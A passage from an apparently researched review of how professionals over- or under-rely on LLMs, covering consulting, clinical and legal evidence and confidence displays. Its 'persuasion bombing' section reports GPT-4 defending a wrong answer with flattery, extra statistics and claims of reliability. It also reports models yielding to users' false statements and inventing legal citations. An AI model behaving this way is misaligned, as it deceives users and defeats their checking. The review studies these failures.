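Even stronger performers did worse with GPT-4, though their decline was smaller. Every consultant had first solved a similar case without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of skill. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that GPT-4 lowered performance on the clothing case by 17% among those who had done best on the first case, compared with 23% overall. These are relative declines, and the overall one equals about 19 percentage points. The control group's results had shown that the case was well within the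 consultants' abilities.

#### Training that included a warning

The training lasted about 30 minutes. Instructors explained how to use GPT-4, showed an example and let the consultants practise on the case they had just solved. According to Candelon and colleagues, the instructors also showed an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned the consultants not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem.

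The trained consultants nevertheless did worse than the untrained ones, by about 11 points. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found this difference significant only at the 10% level, so the training may not have caused it. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of about 1 point to a harm of about 22 points, which makes a substantial benefit from the training unlikely.

Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than the untrained ones, though a warning to be careful should have slowed them down. But the session combined the warning with lessons in prompting. The warning may have made people slightly more careful while the lessons led them to use the model for more of the work. A fairer test of warnings would give one group the warning alone.

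On the shoe tasks, consultants trained to use GPT-4 did slightly better than those who used it without training. Training may help people use a model better on tasks it does well without helping them notice when it does a task badly.

#### Well-written wrong answers

GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations look better. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. Consultants with GPT-4 received higher ratings than those without it, whether or not they had chosen the right brand.

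In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who chose the wrong brand without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, using GPT-4 raised the score by 1.4 to 1.8 points after statistical adjustment. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would therefore have scored about 7, while right recommendations written without AI averaged about 6. Only about 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But a partner who judged drafts by how well they were argued could reasonably have preferred many of the wrong ones.

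LLMs can weaken review by senior staff, a safeguard that firms often depend on. A muddled argument can alert a partner that a junior consultant has not understood the problem, but an LLM can make the argument read clearly without correcting the misunderstanding. The reviewer may also not know that an LLM was used and that the draft therefore needs a different kind of check. Yang, Allen and colleagues, in *GPT in the Loop*, found that managers at a leading consulting firm could not identify content that people had produced with a GPT model when its source was undisclosed.

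Many of the consultants told the researchers informally that they found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that the model wrote the rationale after it had made its recommendation. Such a rationale may show how one could argue for a brand without showing whether the evidence favours it.

#### The cost of rejecting good drafts

On the shoe tasks, the danger was relying on GPT-4 too little, because it raised the average quality of the work by 30% to 34%. Shoe design specialists who later marked the work confirmed the improvement. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed more of the 18 tasks and reached the last one in about a quarter less time.

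Candelon and colleagues found that consultants ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality for every 10% by which their final text departed from GPT-4's draft. They conclude that people's efforts to improve the drafts often made them worse, which would be underreliance. But the result is a correlation. Weaker writers may have made more changes, or people may have rewritten mostly the drafts that were poor to begin with.

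Consultants who accepted every draft from GPT-4 would thus have done well on the shoe task but badly on the clothing company task, and those who distrusted every draft would have had the reverse problem. General advice to trust the model more, or to trust it less, could not have fixed both problems. The consultants needed to recognise which kind of task they had, but the two seemed about equally difficult to people who did this work professionally. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged technological frontier".

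The experiment cannot show how often consultants encounter tasks like the clothing case, because the researchers tested only one such case and chose it knowing that GPT-4 failed at it. They also scored it as right or wrong but graded the shoe tasks on a ten-point scale, so the loss on the clothing case cannot be directly compared with the gain on the shoe tasks. The model dates from spring 2023, and current models might well solve the case. Newer models still have weaknesses, though, and users may find these harder to predict if failures are rarer.

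### Asking the model to defend its answer

People often ask an LLM whether it is sure when they doubt its answer. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied BCG consultants who did this while working on the clothing case. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that they analysed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, and a log of 4,339 prompts.

When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, a pattern that Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues call "persuasion bombing". It first added statistics and other information that supported the same conclusion. If the consultants pressed further, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be open and thorough, but did not change its answer. If they continued, it used a wider range of arguments, restated its logic, presented itself as a reliable analyst and addressed the consultant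 as a partner.

Some of these replies could easily be mistaken for honest checking. GPT-4 sometimes admitted an error but called it minor, or set out a calculation step by step. In one reply it apologised and said the consultant seemed not to have provided any financial data. A consultant who asked a sensible question could receive several new figures and a correction to a small error, while GPT-4 still recommended the same wrong brand.

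Accounts of the study differ on whether it had 72 or 244 consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, which is the number who had GPT-4 for the clothing case. The 72 were therefore probably the members of this larger group who challenged the model. The number of prompts supports this reading, because 72 people would have had to average about 60 each in roughly half an hour to write all 4,339, while 244 people would have averaged a more plausible 18. If this is right, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never tried to validate its answer in a way that the researchers counted. More of the errors may then have come from consultants not questioning GPT-4 than from its skill in replying.

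The analysis describes what GPT-4 wrote, but it gives weaker evidence about how those replies affected the consultants. The researchers did not randomly assign people to question the model, and consultants who challenged it may have been more skilled or more doubtful than the rest. Even comparing their final answers with other people's could not isolate the effect of the replies. An experiment could measure that effect by letting some people question the model and giving others the same time to reread the interview notes.

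There is a stronger reason to regard such questioning as a weak check. A check is useful only if it tends to turn out differently for right and wrong answers. Suppose an LLM is right 80% of the time, and that when a user questions it, it stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it stands by an answer, the probability that the answer is right is:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 81%

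The user is justified in being one percentage point more confident, but will probably feel much surer than that after reading a page of supporting argument. Suppose the user opens the source instead, and this check confirms 98% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. An answer that passes the check has about a 98% chance of being right.

The percentages in this example are invented. GPT-4's usual answer to the BCG case was wrong, so the case can supply only one of the figures the calculation needs, which is how often the model keeps a wrong answer when challenged. Researchers would also have to record how often it keeps a right one. If it kept right answers much more often, its persistence would help users judge whether an answer is right.

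Models also sometimes give in to users who are wrong. Clio cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when a user presented a false statement as fact. When challenged, an LLM may therefore defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, probably depending on the model, the topic and how the user phrases the challenge. A user who does not already know the answer cannot tell from the reply alone which has happened.

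This complicates Schwarcz's view that legal training prepares people to use AI well because lawyers learn to ask follow-up questions, probe ambiguities and raise counterarguments. Such questions can help. In Okumura's tests, a one-sentence request to think about cause and effect usually made models cautious again. But that request named a specific weakness in the reasoning, whereas a request to justify the answer invites more argument for it. A lawyer who asks which words in clause 14 give the client a right to terminate can check the answer against the contract, while asking whether the model is sure about the clause only produces another reply to evaluate. The Minnesota researchers told their students to ask Gemini follow-up questions and also to read the sources themselves.

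Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest asking for neutral, academic answers and using a second AI system to criticise the first. Their study did not test these remedies. A second system would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. If both systems gave the spreadsheet more weight than the interviews, both would choose the wrong brand.

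## Evidence from everyday practice

In experiments, researchers decide how often the LLM is wrong, whereas at work its errors are not controlled and the user may have a patient in the room or a filing due that afternoon. Evidence about these conditions comes from field trials, court records, chat logs and surveys, but few of these sources record what the LLM advised, whether it was right and what the user did. A trial in Kenyan clinics comes closest to recording all three.

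### A field trial in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an LLM assistant in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic medical record with the assistant and 51 to use the record alone. Between April and July 2025, these officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients.

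The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, automatically analysed what the clinical officers entered in the record. Alongside its advice, it showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officers could copy its suggestions into the record, change them or ignore them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officer did not. After adjustment for differences among clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55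 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like the first, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was.

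Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 20 to 10 per 1,000 patients. They estimated a smaller fall, of about five per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The assistant may have improved patients' outcomes a little, but probably not dramatically.

The assistant had a clearer effect on the medical records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and was more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of clinical officers who had the assistant (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). Some of this improvement may not have reached patients, because a clinical officer could copy the assistant's text into the notes without changing the care given. Correct use of antibiotics, for example, did not measurably improve.

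### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red alert:

| Question | Panel's findings |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the clinical officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
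| Was that decision clinically justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

About 92% of the advice was safe or mostly safe, but clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of it, and the panel found 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

Most of those 716 unjustified decisions must have been underreliance. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, so following such advice can explain at most 42 of the decisions. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, and so was every decision about the 82 pieces of advice rated neutral or worse, there would still be 439 cases in which a clinical officer did not fully follow safe or mostly safe advice and the panel saw no good reason for it. The real number is probably higher, since it is unlikely that all 195 decisions to follow the advice were wrong.

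The panel's verdicts are open to doubt. Its members could see the assistant's advice when they judged the clinical officers' decisions, so they may have deferred to it themselves. A clinical officer may also have known something that was not in the record, such as that the patient could not afford a test. And the panel was strict about partial compliance. A similar calculation shows that, of the 573 decisions to follow only part of the advice, it judged at least 289 unjustified, though some of those clinical officers may have acted on the part that mattered most.

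The review also could not detect one kind of overreliance, an omission error in which the assistant showed green for a wrong diagnosis and the clinical officer took this as reassurance. The panel reviewed red alerts, which appeared only when the assistant found fault with what a clinical officer had written.

These results are compatible with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which wrong advice from ChatGPT badly lowered physicians' scores. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, while only about 4% of the Kenyan red alerts came with unsafe or inappropriate advice. The clinical officers might have followed bad advice as readily as the Pakistani physicians did, but they had few chances to do so.

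The advice also came later for the Kenyan clinical officers, who had already written something down when the alert appeared, whereas physicians with a vignette could read ChatGPT's recommendation before settling on an answer. Changing a diagnosis in a vignette takes only a few words, but in a clinic where the median consultation lasts 11 minutes, it may mean questioning the patient again, ordering another test or explaining why the plan has changed. Professionals may accept an LLM's answer too easily before they have formed their own and resist it too much afterwards.

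Ignored advice may also partly explain why patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use of the assistant may have weakened its effect. They add that these clinics already had regular audits and peer review, which left less room for improvement.

### How fabricated citations come to light

A clinical officer's mistake may go unnoticed, but opposing counsel has a strong motive to find a lawyer's. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the citations when opposing counsel and the court challenged them. To support them, they submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

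Other lawyers have made things worse in a similar way. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal over a mortgage foreclosure in which the opposing lawyer noticed that six cited cases did not exist. The lawyer who had cited them called the citations formatting errors and cited more fake cases, then filed a reply brief that acknowledged a serious error but contained still more fake cases. The filings contained 23 fake citations in total.

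Errors can also enter after a lawyer has done proper research. In a Kentucky case that Charlotin lists, a lawyer explained that he had found relevant cases himself, then given them to ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. His filing contained three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. A lawyer in this position may feel that he has already done the checking, because the cases he gave ChatGPT were sound.

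Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He wanted to find out whether such cases were a real problem. The database also includes a few cases in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026. There had been 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

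The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. If these figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. The earlier total is 232 higher than the number Charlotin had found by the end of December 2025, and the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

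### Who was responsible and what the courts did

Most of the people responsible were representing themselves in court, but more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 587, or 39%, involved lawyers. Of these, 4 were from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to the time of the analysis. The early figures are probably less complete because Charlotin was not yet collecting cases.

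A few entries concern other professionals. A German court refused to pay an expert witness anything after finding invented material in the expert's work, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had relied on false quotations.

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and that 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these sums mix penalties with the other side's legal fees. Many courts only issue a warning. At the other extreme, the European human rights court banned a Romanian lawyer over AI use after receiving a submission full of inaccuracies and wrong citations (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

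Courts often punish what a lawyer does after an error is discovered more severely than the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that cases he had cited were fabricated, but he said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern. By then he knew that the LLM's answer was wrong, so he was no longer relying on it. He was suspended for a year and a day, 90 days of which he had to serve. Court records therefore reflect dishonesty as well as automation bias, and the size of a penalty is a poor measure of how carelessly a lawyer relied on an LLM.

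### Why the count does not give a rate

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports one documented hallucination for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about 0.002%. LexBlog cautions that the hallucination count includes only fabrications that someone caught, while the lawsuit total includes every case, whether or not anyone used AI in it.

The number of decisions in a database is the product of several quantities:

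decisions counted = filings × share prepared with AI × share of those with a fabrication × share of fabrications that a court notices and writes about

Researchers want to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain a fabrication, but they know only the number of court decisions that discuss one and, roughly, the total number of filings. Suppose, as an invented example, that the database has 1,000 decisions and there were 10 million filings. If people prepared half of the filings with AI, and courts noticed and wrote about half of the fabrications, then 0.04% of AI-assisted filings contained one. If both shares were 5% instead, the same 1,000 decisions would imply a rate of 4%, a hundred times higher.

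The number of filings prepared with AI is also hard to estimate. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a paper that relied on the software Pangram to detect AI-written text in court filings. The accuracy test the paper cited did not include legal text, and such detectors have tended to mistake non-native English speakers' writing for AI text. Researchers also don't know how many fabrications go unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a case becomes visible only if someone catches the error and a court reports it.

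Even the number of reported cases varies by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database. It found 889 cases with a warning label on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its competitor Westlaw.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 18% of his entries as involving lawyers or law firms, less than half the American share. This doesn't show that British lawyers check more carefully, because Lee includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and nearly half of his entries come from two tribunals where many people appear without a lawyer, the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal. He warns that his figures don't show how often different groups make errors. Similarly, Stanford CIS attributed 64 of 114 American cases to the plaintiff's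 side and 35 to the defendant's, but nobody knows how many filings each side prepared with AI.

To measure how often lawyers accept a fabricated citation, researchers would need to know how many fabricated citations LLMs had given lawyers, including those the lawyers removed before filing. Even the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication would not be enough. The trials with law students do not provide the number of fabricated citations given either.

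Court records probably also misrepresent the kinds of error that lawyers accept, because invented cases are among the easiest to catch. Hicks describes subtler errors, such as relying on a decision that a court has since set aside or conceding a point unnecessarily. A fall in invented citations could therefore mean that lawyers are checking more, that LLMs are inventing fewer cases or that opponents are less likely to notice the remaining errors.

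### What users write back to an LLM

Chat logs include ordinary exchanges as well as the ones that ended badly. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (November 2026) examined 489,283 LLM answers, each along with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections, one of publicly shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT chats that people had agreed to contribute to research.

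An LLM sorted the users' replies, 368,644 of which responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation, and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users did one or the other in 28.7% of these cases and carried on without any visible check in the rest.

These users often had few sources they could check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Exporting the conversations may have removed some links, so users may have seen more than the logs contain.

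Conversations also varied widely around the average. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth were checking or challenging at least 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common when the user had opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than with a writing task (5.2%). One possible reason is that users find out quickly when code fails but get no such signal from a flawed paragraph. If so, the drafting that lawyers and consultants do with LLMs may be among the work that users question least.

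Checking one answer did not seem to make users much more likely to check later ones. Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity than users who had not. But most of this gap existed because users in some conversations were sceptical throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the estimated gap ranged from −3 to +8 points, depending on the method.

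The 28.7% figure counts only checks that appear in what users typed to the LLM, so it is not the share of answers that people verify. It misses anyone who opened the source in another window. It also leaves out the last answer in every conversation, because no reply followed it, and that may often be the answer a user copied into a document or checked elsewhere. But the figure includes users who only asked the LLM whether it was sure, which is a weak check.

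Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the logs can't be used to work out how often people accepted wrong ones. A user who carried on without checking or challenging an answer may have been right to do so. The study did not look at professionals separately, and people who share a conversation publicly may choose an unusual one. When the LLM labelled a reply as checking or challenging, a human reviewer agreed about nine times in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the LLM had missed.

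### What professionals say about checking

Surveys can reach professionals whom the chat logs do not identify. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026) commissioned a year-long study of generative AI at one mid-sized British accounting firm. Of the more than 200 staff who answered its surveys, 72% worried that AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. While 74% said that it sped up their tasks, only 22% said that it had substantially increased how much work they got through. Part of that gap might be due to time spent checking, or to the kind of work they gave to AI, since the most common uses were writing emails, editing text and summarising meetings or documents. The published findings do not include a measure of how often staff checked the AI's output.

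For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they had used AI at work. The workers reported how much critical thinking they did on each task, which is close to reporting how much they checked. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. This fits the idea that trust in AI makes people check less, but the same pattern would appear if people sensibly relaxed on tasks that the AI does well. The study did not test whether people who reported less critical thinking accepted more errors.

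Lawyers describe themselves as stricter. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who work on matters such as mergers, contracts and compliance rather than lawsuits. Thirteen had two years' experience or less. Fifteen said their legal responsibility for the work made even small AI errors serious, and participants insisted that a lawyer must review everything an LLM produces. One described tracing each regulation an LLM cited back to the official text. Several found that such checking could take longer than doing the work without AI.

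Their accounts also show how an error might get past a lawyer who does check. One participant gives an LLM the background to a matter and asks for a checklist to avoid missing important steps. The list could well remind the lawyer of something they would have forgotten. But if the LLM leaves out a step, a lawyer who says "I check everything" may have checked only what the LLM wrote and still make an omission error, as the solicitor did with the renewal clause.

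Self-reports can't establish how well these professionals check, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. One lawyer may also use "review" to mean a quick reread, while another uses it to mean a search through the original documents. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, which makes it awkward to tell an interviewer that they skip it. Similarly, the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm later described a stricter standard than the one they had followed.

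Comparing what people say with the work they hand in would be useful, and a study of law students at the University of Wollongong did part of this. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer there, describes it in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. He taught a class how to use generative AI responsibly, including how to verify its output, and then let the students use it for an assignment on self-driving vehicles. Of the 72 students, 28 allowed him to study their work.

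Few of the students cited sources that did not exist. More often, a real source did not support what the student had written. One student claimed that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source made this claim only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a medium-sized European city.

Alimardani suggests that the students may have experienced "verification drift", in which people start out cautious but gradually come to trust an LLM's polished answers and stop checking them. This resembles the complacency that researchers found in the flight simulator, and it plausibly explains how a careful person ends up with unchecked errors. But the study did not track the students' checking over time, so it cannot show that their caution faded. Some may never have checked much, and others may have run out of time. Students also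 misread sources without AI, and the study had no comparison group to show how often.

Alimardani's own marking is better evidence of how hard checking is. He missed several of the errors at first and found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. The 72% of accountants who worry about errors and the lawyers who say they review everything may be sincere, but few of them are likely to have several hours for each document, so much of their checking is probably less thorough than his.

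## Tests of confidence displays and warnings

Professionals could check an LLM's work much faster if they knew which claims were most likely to be wrong. Confidence displays are meant to help by showing the model's confidence in its answer, and some models decline to answer when their confidence is low. General warnings only remind users that any answer might be wrong.

### What a confidence signal has to do

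A confidence signal reduces errors only if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, and if users act on the difference. Good calibration does not guarantee either. Suppose an LLM answers 100 questions about contracts, gets 80 right and shows "80% confident" beside every answer. The display is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a solicitor find the 20 wrong answers. A solicitor with time to check 25 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find about 5 of the errors.

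Now suppose the same LLM shows two levels of confidence, both accurate:

| Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| 32% | 25 | 8 | 17 |

The solicitor would find 17 of the 20 errors by checking the 25 answers marked 32%. The LLM is no more accurate than before and the display is no better calibrated, but the display now discriminates between right and wrong answers.

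Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly. The constant 80% display has an AUC of 0.5, and the two-level display has an AUC of 0.875.

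Real models fall somewhere in between, depending largely on how researchers obtain the confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculated it from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers. It scored about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. Users normally don't see these probabilities. They can ask the model how confident it is, but Steyvers and colleagues note that the confidence it states tends to be less accurate.

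In some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *CardioLens* (2026), a test of models that interpret heart scans, found that one model's average confidence was 0.897 when its diagnosis was right and 0.899 when it was wrong. Another model averaged 0.973 and 0.975, respectively. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a partial explanation: a model's reported confidence depends more on whether it commits to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

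*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study that used artificial cases about a single diagnostic choice, concluded that its data did not support dismissing medical models' confidence as generally uninformative. Because the evidence is mixed, a hospital or law firm would have to test whether its own model's confidence is informative for its own kind of work before showing it to staff.

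### Better trust without better decisions

Before LLMs became common, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence displays in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by showing people an AI's confidence score with each prediction. The scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. According to Palod and colleagues, people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones when both had similar confidence scores. The solicitor would have the same difficulty picking out the 8 right answers among the 25 marked 32%.

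Other early results were more favourable. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, mention earlier work in which numerical confidence improved people's performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it was. That could happen if people were rejecting too much good advice, as Amira did in the contract example, because exaggerated confidence would lead them to accept more of it. It would probably harm someone who already accepted too much advice.

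### What people do when a model expresses doubt

LLMs can also express doubt in words. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested this with people who used an LLM search engine to look up medical information. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced reliance less.

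Steyvers and colleagues then measured how well people could judge an LLM's answers from its ordinary explanations. They recruited 301 members of the American public across several experiments. In the first set, 122 people each read 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information that the models' internal confidence contained about which answers were wrong.

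The other 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had made to sound more or less confident. An answer might begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People's estimates rose and fell strongly with the wording. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt could therefore lead people to reject good answers as well as bad ones.

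Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of wording answers to reflect the model's confidence by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match it. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right, but they did no better when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

The likely reason is that participants had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM would have been right 39% of the time. A lawyer who sees that an LLM is unsure about a clause can check the contract, so a good signal might help professionals more than it helped these participants. This is a guess, because the researchers simulated the matching afterwards and tested no professionals.

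### Uncertainty about a whole answer or its parts

An LLM's answer often contains several claims, and a single score cannot show which of them is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays on 192 American adults with university degrees but no medical occupation. Each person judged an LLM's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

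One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
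|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models, and the paper gives slightly different ones elsewhere, including 47.2% for wrong answers accepted without a display. In both sets, none of the displays made people more accurate or clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The shaded words made people accept more answers overall, which helped them when the LLM was right and hurt them when it was wrong. When people saw a score for the whole answer, they accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, though these differences may be due to chance.

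People shown the diagram of reasoning steps opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But their accuracy did not improve, and a professional who did the same would be replacing an independent check with the model's own description of its uncertainty.

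The experiment tested the kind of displays that ordinary models might produce. The researchers included a balance of high and low uncertainty among the eight questions, but did not choose answers based on how good their uncertainty estimates were, so the displays may have given little information about which answers were wrong. A display that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones could help more, especially if it pointed to something the user could act on. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programmers finished tasks faster when a tool highlighted code they would probably need to edit.

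### Percentages, labels and words

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% said it was important to know when a model is unsure about medical advice, while 77% said the same for legal matters. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked an answer.

People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Seeing "85% confident" could make such a user less careful, even though the display is meant to encourage care.

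Warren and colleagues then compared different indicators in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, it was either high or low and appeared in one of these forms:

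- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a plain label or a more prominent speech bubble that gave the confidence as high or low
- wording in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree", together with icons for sources

People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the confidence indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. High confidence did not raise the ratings of right answers significantly more than those of wrong ones. If the same is true at work, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer will make it more believable.

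The form of the confidence indicator did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the answer was. Plain labels produced slightly higher trust ratings than percentages, which is an improvement only if the answer is right. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the indicators disappeared.

The sample was large, but the experiment measured first impressions. Participants saw one answer and did not check it or use it to make a decision. A doctor who used the same display for months could learn how often "high confidence" answers were wrong, if the outcomes became known.

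### Models that decline to answer

A model can withhold an answer instead of showing low confidence in it. In the contract example, withholding the 25 answers marked 32% would remove 17 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Of the remaining 75, 96% would be right. The solicitor would have to answer the other 25 questions alone, and would need to get at least 9 right to end up with more right answers overall than by accepting all of the model's answers.

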